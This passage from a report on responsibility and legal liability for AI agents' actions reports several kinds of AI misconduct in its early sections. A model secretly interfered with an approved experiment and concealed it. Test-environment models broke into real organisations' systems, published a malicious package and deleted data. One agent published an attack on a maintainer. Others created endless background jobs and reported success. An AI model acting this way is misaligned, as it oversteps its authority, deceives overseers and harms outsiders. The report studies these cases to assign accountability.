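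In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) kept the scenario fixed and changed the model. The agent works on a fictional research project and has to run an approved experiment that it had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in a total of 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

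This is good evidence that the model matters, but weak evidence about how the models rank. Lynch and colleagues point out that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. A model that hides nothing in 20 runs could still hide things up to about 16% of the time. They also developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A scenario developed on other models might have elicited the behaviour from those models instead.

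### Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The user, scaffold and model all contributed to the incidents. The prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and it didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. The test environment came from an outside company, which Anthropic's first report names as Irregular, and was misconfigured, which left an internet connection open. The models then carried on despite signs that the systems they had reached were real.

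The open connection is a but-for cause of the harm, because a model with no route to the internet can't break into anything on it. Establishing this doesn't require a rerun, though reruns are useful for working out what the models were responding to. A model that stopped at the first clear sign that a real company was involved would also have prevented most of the harm. Each component therefore seems to account for nearly all of the harm when it alone is removed, as in the joinery example.

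The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository and got into a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

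Anthropic then reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to publishing the package, and edited what it saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It gave up its original route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

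A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the decision. A test of whether the instruction mattered could therefore give very different results depending on where the investigator inserted it.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and its reasoning described the company's website as real. It downloaded user data and deleted a record. In reruns from the point where it found the site, it interacted with the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business barely changed this (67%). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions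 were read-only. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, which the original prompt had left open.

An unnamed research model broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, and the transcript alone is weak evidence that the model behaves well once it learns its target is real. Replacing the name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero, so the name did matter.

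The scaffold also contributed by not giving the models a working way to end a task they couldn't finish, which an investigator who considered only the open connection and the model would have missed. The research model couldn't finish its task because its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In reruns with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the incident found last, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the scaffold stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside organisation's system.

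Anthropic also substituted other models at the decision points. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of reruns, and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. In the research model's incident, though, Opus 5 almost never held back. A substituted model in these reruns chooses the next step from another model's history, so the results don't show whether it would have reached that point by itself. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise from the beginning in a simulated environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the real rates may be lower. Some models also wrote that everything was simulated, which was true in this exercise.

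Part of the model's contribution comes from a choice made during training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other because its staff found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake. In later experiments, adding more of these exercises reduced the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

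In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The reruns are better evidence, but they also have weaknesses. Most started partway through an incident, after the model had begun to misbehave, and other models often produced the simulated responses and judged the results. Anthropic also trained the models, wrote the test prompts and chose which reruns to do. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, initially for eight weeks.

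## Assigning responsibility among the people and companies involved

Reruns help show what caused an agent's action, but people can be responsible in ways other than causing it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, separates three senses of "responsible". A person is causally responsible if they played a part in what happened, and morally responsible if praise or blame would be fair. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The timber supplier's reminder helped cause the 03:00 complaint, but nobody would blame the supplier.

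Most of the disagreement about AI agents concerns moral responsibility. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, is a good case for comparing the main views. For simplicity, assume that the operator wrote the agent's entire combative personality file, then stopped watching, and never ordered the attack.

### The view that a human always initiates

Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, argues that people who deploy an agent let it choose the method but still choose almost everything else, including the goal, the tools, the data, the identity it uses and the points where it must stop or ask. If the agent picks an unsafe method, the fault lies in one of those choices. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent breaches its limits, it was people who set its objective, permissions and boundary.

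*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) explains how the word "autonomous" can lead people to overlook human responsibility for an AI system's actions. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers since Kant have used the word for a being that can give itself moral law. Anyone who confuses the two meanings can treat "the system acted autonomously" as a full explanation and stop looking for the people who set its permissions.

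On this view, the operator is responsible for the attack because they supplied the goal, the blog and the personality file. That seems right, but others may also be responsible, and people who hold the view point to different parties. Trent points mostly to the organisation that deploys the agent. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, points to the developer and argues that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses on the scaffold, as a proxy for its designer, because the scaffold determines whether and how to carry out what the model returns.

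Higgins was writing about OpenAI's agents breaking into outside databases during the company's own training and testing, where OpenAI was both developer and deployer. In the MJ Rathbun case, the developer and deployer were different parties. Higgins also infers from the lack of a rule against hacking that OpenAI wanted to see whether its agents would do it, but the rule could also have been missing because of an oversight.

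### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. Responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide and having suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

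A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and no operator had told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

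Matthias adds that autonomous agents act where their creators can't see them, so a creator may hear of a fault too late to intervene. MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't watching the agent either, but could have been. The agent also learns differently from the lift. OpenClaw agents change between runs mainly by rewriting text files, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct knowledge stored as explicit symbols. It is much harder to predict how a model will react to those files.

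*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that people can be responsible for things they don't control. For example, suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but can be responsible for the injury because they knowingly took the risk. People who use autonomous systems can likewise be responsible for harm if they foresaw that kind of harm or should have. According to the chapter, a responsibility gap can arise only if the consequences were unforeseeable or another condition of responsibility is missing.

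That reply works well against MJ Rathbun's operator. They gave a combative agent a blog and sent it to work among strangers who might reject its code. Nobody could have predicted that particular post, but a hostile post about somebody was foreseeable. Foresight hardly matters for the six days the agent kept running after the attack, since by then the operator knew the post had been badly received.

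Two other problems can look like a responsibility gap. In the first, somebody is responsible but the public can't find them, as was the case here until the operator came forward. The second is the "problem of many hands", which the chapter illustrates with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Crew members had left doors open or failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each should answer for. Agent incidents that involve a user, a deployer and two developers usually resemble the ferry case more than Matthias's lift.

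Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, proved a formal version of the gap. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individual parties:

- A party bears responsibility only if it contributed causally.
- Its share can't exceed its ability to predict the outcome.
- At least one party bears a share that isn't trivial.
- The shares cover the whole outcome.

In this model, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions once the agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. As a simple illustration, suppose two parties share responsibility and each one's limited foresight caps its share at 40%. The shares add up to at most 80%, so nobody answers for at least 20%.

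The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions. The driver with epilepsy couldn't predict the crash either, but most people wouldn't reduce the driver's responsibility to match. The condition that shares must cover everything is also debatable. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance without blaming anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest making groups jointly accountable where individual shares fall short.

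### Dividing responsibility by stage

Another approach assigns an owner to each decision that leads to an action. TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, an opinion piece by the software entrepreneur Petr Svoboda, distinguishes four roles. The actor carries out the change, the delegator gave the actor authority, the authorisation mechanism checks whether this particular action is allowed, and the accountable owner accepted the risk of letting agents take this kind of action.

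MJ Rathbun was the actor, and its operator was both delegator and owner. Almost nothing checked the agent's actions, so the operator is responsible for that gap as well as for writing the file, and separately for not stopping the agent later. Separating these failures is more useful than giving a single verdict, because each suggests a different remedy.

Rules can also leave no one responsible for a stage. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six open-source projects and finds that only LLVM and matplotlib cover autonomous agents. The other four make "the contributor" responsible but don't address what happens if there is no human contributor.

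Dividing responsibility can make each person seem less to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to read about an AI that hacked bank accounts for a user and to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| Story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
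| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The same, with the AI described as a language model and an agentic tool | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) |

The user did the same thing in the last two stories. Carro and Lagnado recruited separate participants for each, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. In another version, they added a developer who had skipped safety tests, and ratings of the user fell again, even though the user had now left the system unsupervised. These ratings are opinions about invented cases and don't show how much blame anyone deserves. Investigators should still separate scaffold from model, but they need to check that the user's share hasn't shrunk merely because the list of parties got longer.

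### Holding the developer to account for the model's habits

A fourth view treats the model's trained dispositions as a separate source of the action and holds the model's developer responsible for them. This view is based on Shapira and colleagues' observation that an agent's behaviour comes partly from the company that trained the model and partly from the owner, who writes the agent's instruction files and sets its permissions. Anthropic accepted something similar when it said that releasing the less cautious version of Mythos 5 was a mistake.

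MJ Rathbun's file contained no request for an attack, so the attack came partly from the model. The model's developer could reply that the user asked for an aggressive character. That is partly fair, but developers can expect users to write such characters and can test how their models respond. Rerunning the same file with several models would help settle this. The public doesn't know which company's model wrote the original attack.

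*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the agent's operational parameters. If that means only the file, the tools and the timer, it leaves out the people who decided how to train the model. The developer's responsibility needn't reduce the operator's, just as a manufacturer's fault for bad brakes doesn't reduce the fault of a driver who speeds.

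### Moral crumple zones

The nearest person can also get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a person who had limited control over the technology protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but the design had left them without vital information, and managers had let a pipe problem continue for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor.

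She argues that the rules themselves can direct blame towards the operator, which makes this more than ordinary scapegoating. Aviation standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but if the plane then crashes, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

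The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the technicians could hardly have known about the fault, and that the press reported it only after months of investigation.

Experiments also give mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people shift responsibility onto the human when a person and an AI share a task, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more if it had chosen the illegal means. Perhaps people judge a human who works alongside an AI differently from one who only instructs it.

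A simple test of whether someone is in a moral crumple zone is to list what they could see, change and stop at the time. MJ Rathbun's operator could do all three and chose not to, so they aren't in one. Dana comes much closer, since she controlled only the checklist and was asleep when the complaint went out. Adding a human reviewer can create the same problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

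### Terms of service for coding agents

Contracts often put responsibility on the user before anything has happened. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, analysed 14 documents covering nine providers' coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026:

| Provider | Documents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of use; service terms |
| GitHub Copilot | Terms for additional products; product-specific terms |
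| Anthropic | Consumer terms; acceptable use policy |
| JetBrains | AI service terms; AI terms |
| Google | General terms; Gemini Code Assist licence |
| Amazon (CodeWhisperer) | Service level agreement |
| Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph | One set of terms each |

Two researchers independently read the documents and compared how they dealt with ownership, liability, data and delegated use. Usually, the user owns what the tool produces and must make sure it is correct and legal. GitHub makes users fully responsible for the suggestions they accept from Copilot. Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain losses or claims arising from their use. Anthropic's terms explicitly include "Actions", such as manipulating software. They put the use of Actions at the customer's risk and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid.

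Treude concludes that these documents treat an agent's behaviour as "an extension of user intent", however much the agent did by itself. Under that approach, even the express order for hinges would count as Dana's use of the tool. The pattern is clear for most of the providers, but the paper goes too far in claiming it for all nine. Amazon's only document is a service level agreement from 2023, and the findings include no example from it. The terms divide risk only between a provider and its customer, so they don't show who is morally responsible or what an injured outsider can claim.

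Treude proposes recording separately who is responsible for initiating an action, approving the plan, executing the change, and merging or deploying it. Teams would keep this record as part of their normal work rather than reconstruct it after a failure. For agents that run on timers, "initiating" needs dividing further. In the Mill Lane case, it would have to cover Dana's wish, the model's plan and the timer.

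### An owner for every schedule

In practice, a deployer can avoid much of this argument by naming owners in advance. Letting an agent act without asking doesn't remove the human decision, as TechFinitive's article points out, but moves it earlier, to when somebody set the limits. These rules make that decision visible:

- **A named owner.** Every schedule and standing instruction belongs to one person, with a deputy. The owner must be able to read it, change it and stop it, or the name only creates a moral crumple zone.
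- **A review date.** The owner confirms that the job is still wanted and that its wording still fits. If nobody renews it by that date, it pauses. Jobs that spend money or contact outsiders need earlier dates than jobs that only write summaries.
- **A rule for leavers.** When an owner leaves or changes role, their jobs pause until somebody else has read the full text and accepted them. Moving jobs automatically to a manager who has never seen them doesn't count. Without such a rule, a job can keep running for years, as Claude Tag's routines can.
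- **A separate owner for scaffold defaults.** Somebody who understands the software checks its timers, default prompts and built-in jobs at installation and after every upgrade. Dana can't reasonably own text that she doesn't know exists.

Jobs that the agent creates need the same treatment. Shapira and colleagues saw agents turn short requests into permanent background processes with no end condition, then report success and move on. A new job should therefore have an end date and run only if someone has approved it after seeing its text. That person should be its owner.

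### A filled-in example for a nightly agent

Suppose the joinery now runs an agent at 02:00 on weeknights to compare invoices with delivery notes. Tom owns the business, and Aisha looks after its computers. On 1 December 2026 they agree on this allocation:

| What | Who answers for it | What that involves | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "Compare new invoices with delivery notes. Draft a query about any difference. Send nothing." | Dana | Keeping the wording clear and up to date | 1 March 2027 |
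| The 02:00 schedule | Dana, with Tom as deputy | Deciding whether it should still run, and stopping it if not | 1 March 2027, or it pauses |
| Approving each query | Dana, or Tom when she is away | Checking the draft against the invoice before sending it | Every working morning |
| Logins | Aisha | Making sure the agent can read mail and save drafts but can't send | 1 March 2027 |
| Scaffold defaults at the joinery | Aisha | Checking timers, default prompts and built-in jobs | Every upgrade |
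| Choice of model | Tom, advised by Aisha | Trying a new model on old invoices before switching | Every change |
| Time and staff for all this | Tom | Keeping the number of drafts manageable | 1 March 2027 |
| The scaffold's code and published defaults | The scaffold developer | Fixing faults and announcing changes | Outside the joinery's control |
| The model's trained habits | The model developer | Testing for overreach and warning customers | Outside the joinery's control |

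The last two rows record what the joinery expects of those companies. These rows don't bind the companies, whose terms may put the same risks back on the joinery.

Suppose an upgrade turns on a proactive job, and the agent emails a supplier at 02:10. Dana had said to send nothing, so she isn't responsible for the email. Aisha is responsible for the agent's login being able to send mail, and for the new job if the release notes mentioned it. If they didn't, the scaffold developer is responsible for the undisclosed change, but Aisha is still responsible for the login.

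If the agent instead drafts an unfair complaint and Dana sends it without reading it, she is responsible for sending it. Holding her responsible would be much less fair if she had only ten minutes each morning to clear 80 drafts. Tom would then be responsible for giving her an approval job that nobody could do properly.

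## When a contract made by an agent binds the person behind it

The joinery's rules about who answers for what are private. The hinge supplier that received the £85 express order in November had never seen Dana's instructions and had no reason to ask for them. It sent the hinges and then an invoice. Whether the joinery has to pay depends on contract law, under which an order can bind the business even if it falls outside the delegated scope.

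### Why software is not a legal agent

Engineers call the joinery's software an agent, but lawyers use the word for a relationship between persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law. One person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. In law, a program can't consent to anything or owe anyone loyalty.

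Lawyers still borrow three ideas from agency law, because they deal with a similar problem: somebody other than the principal made the deal.

| Doctrine | What it requires | The £85 express order |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the act | Doubtful: Dana wanted the kitchen on time but never mentioned paying extra |
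| Apparent authority | An outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, because of something the principal said or did | Likely: the joinery let the agent write to suppliers from its address, and express delivery is an ordinary thing to buy |
| Ratification | The principal learns the facts and accepts the act anyway | Yes, if Dana pays the invoice knowing how the order arose |

Actual authority is the hardest to apply to software because it depends on what the agent believes. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends only on the principal's conduct and the outsider's belief. A limit that Dana never told the supplier about wouldn't defeat apparent authority.

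### Rules that attribute the order to the user

Some statutes avoid the question of authority by treating whatever the software does as an act of the person using it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for American states, and by the end of 2021 every state except New York had enacted a version. The act defines an electronic agent as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to records without a person's review, which covers an agent that runs on a timer.

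Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". California's version, which FindLaw lists as current on 1 January 2026, and Ohio's, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, have the same wording. According to the official comments, when no person is involved, the intention to make a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's software. One example is a computer that someone has programmed to order goods when stock data meet set conditions.

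The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let software act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to courts to adapt the definition. The Act does not change most of contract law, including the rules on mistake.

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that deals with international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no legal force until a state enacts it, and the General Assembly recommended that all states consider doing so. The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, expressly covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, such as most language models in use.

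Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests considering who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. That person doesn't need to have known about the particular action, and can't escape attribution just because "the outcome was unexpected". The express order would therefore seem attributable to the joinery, which might have a separate claim against the scaffold or model developer.

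Article 8 offers a limited way out, and states can leave it out when they enact the rest. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

Both are necessary, so the joinery must prove more than its own surprise. Article 8 applies even when the system worked as designed but produced something strange. Businesses can also agree on a different rule in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

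### A promise from an airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

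In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

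The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The damages appear to be $10 too low. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but the tribunal used $1,630.36.)

The tribunal decided Moffatt v. Air Canada as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, although people sometimes cite the case as if the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for relying on careless information, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot's words were a binding promise. The case is good evidence that a company will struggle to disown what its software tells customers. It is much weaker evidence that an order placed by an agent binds the person behind it, since the seller then wants the price and not just compensation for relying on what it was told.

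### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Even if an order is attributed to the person using the software, a mistake can make the contract void. Under Singapore common law, this happens when one party is mistaken about an important term and the other party knows about the mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied that rule to contracts that two programs had made without any human knowing at the time.

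Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers that kept its market going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers, and the program stopped working properly. By 19 April few offers were left. The exchange's software calculated from those few offers that two customers might be unable to repay the Ether they had borrowed, and it bought Ether for them at the best price available.

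The cheapest offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether into its software for when there was too little market data. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04, and B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for 309 Ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

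Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had believed they would pay something close to the market price. The majority of the court rejected this, partly because the customers weren't mistaken about a term of the contract. Both programs had arrived at the price exactly as their programmers intended, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

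Second, B2C2 didn't know about any mistake. Since the programs were deterministic, the court considered what the programmer knew. It asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

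The majority considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code and what he learned up to the moment of the trades, so that nobody could discover a mistake, leave the program running to exploit it and then plead ignorance. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen the trades as the result of a serious error. Boonen's email made it obvious that the answer was yes. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them haven't agreed to accept every malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity, a more flexible body of rules that lets a court protect an innocent third party who has since bought the goods.

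The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human check that the parties had chosen to do without. That reasoning is persuasive for professional traders on an exchange where completed orders were described as irreversible in the terms, but less so for six people in a joinery who probably never thought about whether to have such a check.

### When a model chose the terms

The programmer test worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had typed the number himself, but nobody typed the joinery's £85. Neither the model developer nor the scaffold developer has heard of the joinery, and Dana wrote only a sentence about a kitchen. The Singapore Court of Appeal also allowed for the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would include Dana, but she knew nothing about the term in dispute. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of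 its own".

The test gives an odd result if the seller uses a model too. Suppose a sales clerk sees that an order has two unintended zeros and accepts it without saying anything. The clerk's knowledge normally counts as the company's, so the buyer can escape the contract. Now suppose the seller's model receives the same order, writes in its working notes that the buyer has probably misplaced a decimal point, and accepts. Nobody at the company reads the notes, and nobody designed the system to exploit mistakes. Under a strict programmer test, the company knew nothing and can keep the deal, so replacing the clerk with a model has improved its legal position.

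A court could treat the notes as the company's knowledge, but Anthropic's test incidents show that such notes can mislead. Mance's test and Article 8 look more workable here because they depend on what the company ought to have realised, so a court doesn't have to determine anyone's state of mind when no person was present.

*Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a more basic objection to binding the user. It questions whether attributing intention to the user goes too far once an AI sets the terms by its own "judgement". It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. By that reasoning, the instruction "Make sure the Mill Lane kitchen doesn't run late" isn't a promise to pay for express delivery.

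This is a good description of what Dana intended, but the supplier never saw her sentence. Courts in common-law countries mostly judge intention by what the other side could reasonably understand, and the supplier could reasonably take an ordinary-looking request from the joinery's address as an order. Scholz's rule would also reward carelessness, because a vaguer instruction would make the contract easier to escape.

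### Kolt's analysis and the case for treating agents as tools

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong between a user and an AI agent. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, summarises Kolt's concern about authority, which is that it may be unclear what the principal has communicated and how much discretion the agent has.

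Employers manage agency problems with human employees through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work as well on AI agents, which may act too fast for anyone to monitor and make decisions that people can't interpret. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activities visible.

UNCITRAL takes a different view in its guide, describing automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". If that is right, the question of authority doesn't arise for the joinery's agent, any more than it would for a fax machine. The joinery placed the order, and the supplier doesn't need to investigate what Dana told the software. This approach is simple and protects outsiders who can't see the instructions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* raises another objection, that the agency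 approach relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil-law and other legal systems.

The tool view better explains who made the contract, but it helps less in deciding when a strange order should not be binding. Even the Model Law bases that decision on what each side could reasonably expect. Judges have long considered such expectations in cases about apparent authority, so Kolt's comparison remains useful even if no court ever calls software an agent.

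### An order for 10,000 drawer runners

Suppose Dana has told the joinery's agent to "Top up the drawer runners from the stock sheet". Every Monday for a year, the agent has ordered about 100 from the same supplier, at £2 each. One Monday the sheet gives the quantity needed as "100.00", and the model orders 10,000. The supplier accepts within seconds and expects £20,000 instead of the usual £200. Whether the order binds the joinery may depend on which country's law governs it.

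Both the American Act and the Model Law attribute the order to the joinery, even though it was unexpected. Dana is a person, so ordinary agency law applies to her, and she isn't personally the buyer because she set up the job on her employer's behalf.

The American Act's special rule for slips doesn't help here, because it covers only errors by individuals. If Dana herself had typed 10,000 on the supplier's automated website, and the site had given her no chance to correct it, she could have cancelled. She would have had to tell the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and take no benefit from them. When the buyer's own software makes the error, the parties have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake, unless they had agreed on a security check that would have caught it.

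To use the law of mistake, the joinery has to show that it was wrong about a term. The supplier could cite *Quoine* and reply that the software produced the quantity, and that the joinery's only error was to trust its software. But the programs in *Quoine* did what their programmers had laid down, whereas nobody had laid down 10,000. The joinery therefore has a better argument than Quoine did, though no certainty of winning. The rest depends on how the supplier accepted:

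| How the supplier accepted | Majority in *Quoine* | Mance's test | Article 8, where enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk noticed the error and kept quiet | No contract | No contract | The supplier can't rely on the order |
| A fixed program accepted any order in stock | The contract stands, unless the programmer or operator set out to exploit such mistakes | A court could undo it if any reasonable supplier would have seen the error | The supplier can't rely on the order if it ought to have known |
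| A model accepted | Not decided | As for a fixed program | As for a fixed program |

English courts may be unable to take Mance's approach because, as the majority noted, they seem to have no equitable power to undo a contract for one side's mistake.

The order history would be the joinery's best evidence in most of these cases, because a hundredfold jump after a year of similar orders is hard to miss. Under Article 8 the joinery also has to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the order, and the supplier might point out that agents overstepped in 19.2% of the test runs by Zhang and colleagues. But expecting an agent to overstep sometimes is different from expecting it to buy nearly two years' worth of drawer runners. It would damage the joinery's case much more than this figure if Dana had ignored an earlier error of the same kind.

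Apparent authority depends on much the same evidence. A court that treated the agent like a purchasing clerk would ask what the joinery had led the supplier to believe. By paying for a year of orders, the joinery had shown that the account could buy runners in roughly those quantities. An order for 150 would therefore bind it, even if Dana had privately set a limit of 120. An order for 10,000 probably wouldn't, unless the joinery had made it believable, such as by telling the supplier about a large new project. A supplier could object that software is only a tool and can't be compared to a clerk, but the same facts would still show what the supplier ought to have known.

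Dana's actions on Tuesday could matter more than any of this. If she learns about the order and lets the workshop start fitting the runners, the joinery has probably ratified it. She can't keep 300 and return the rest unless the supplier agrees, because the *Restatement* doesn't allow a principal to ratify only part of a transaction. She should tell the supplier about the error at once, preferably before it sends anything, and not open any boxes that arrive. She should also stop the job before the following Monday.

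## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

The drawer-runner supplier chose to do business with the joinery, but an agent can also harm people who made no such choice. Contract law gives them little protection.

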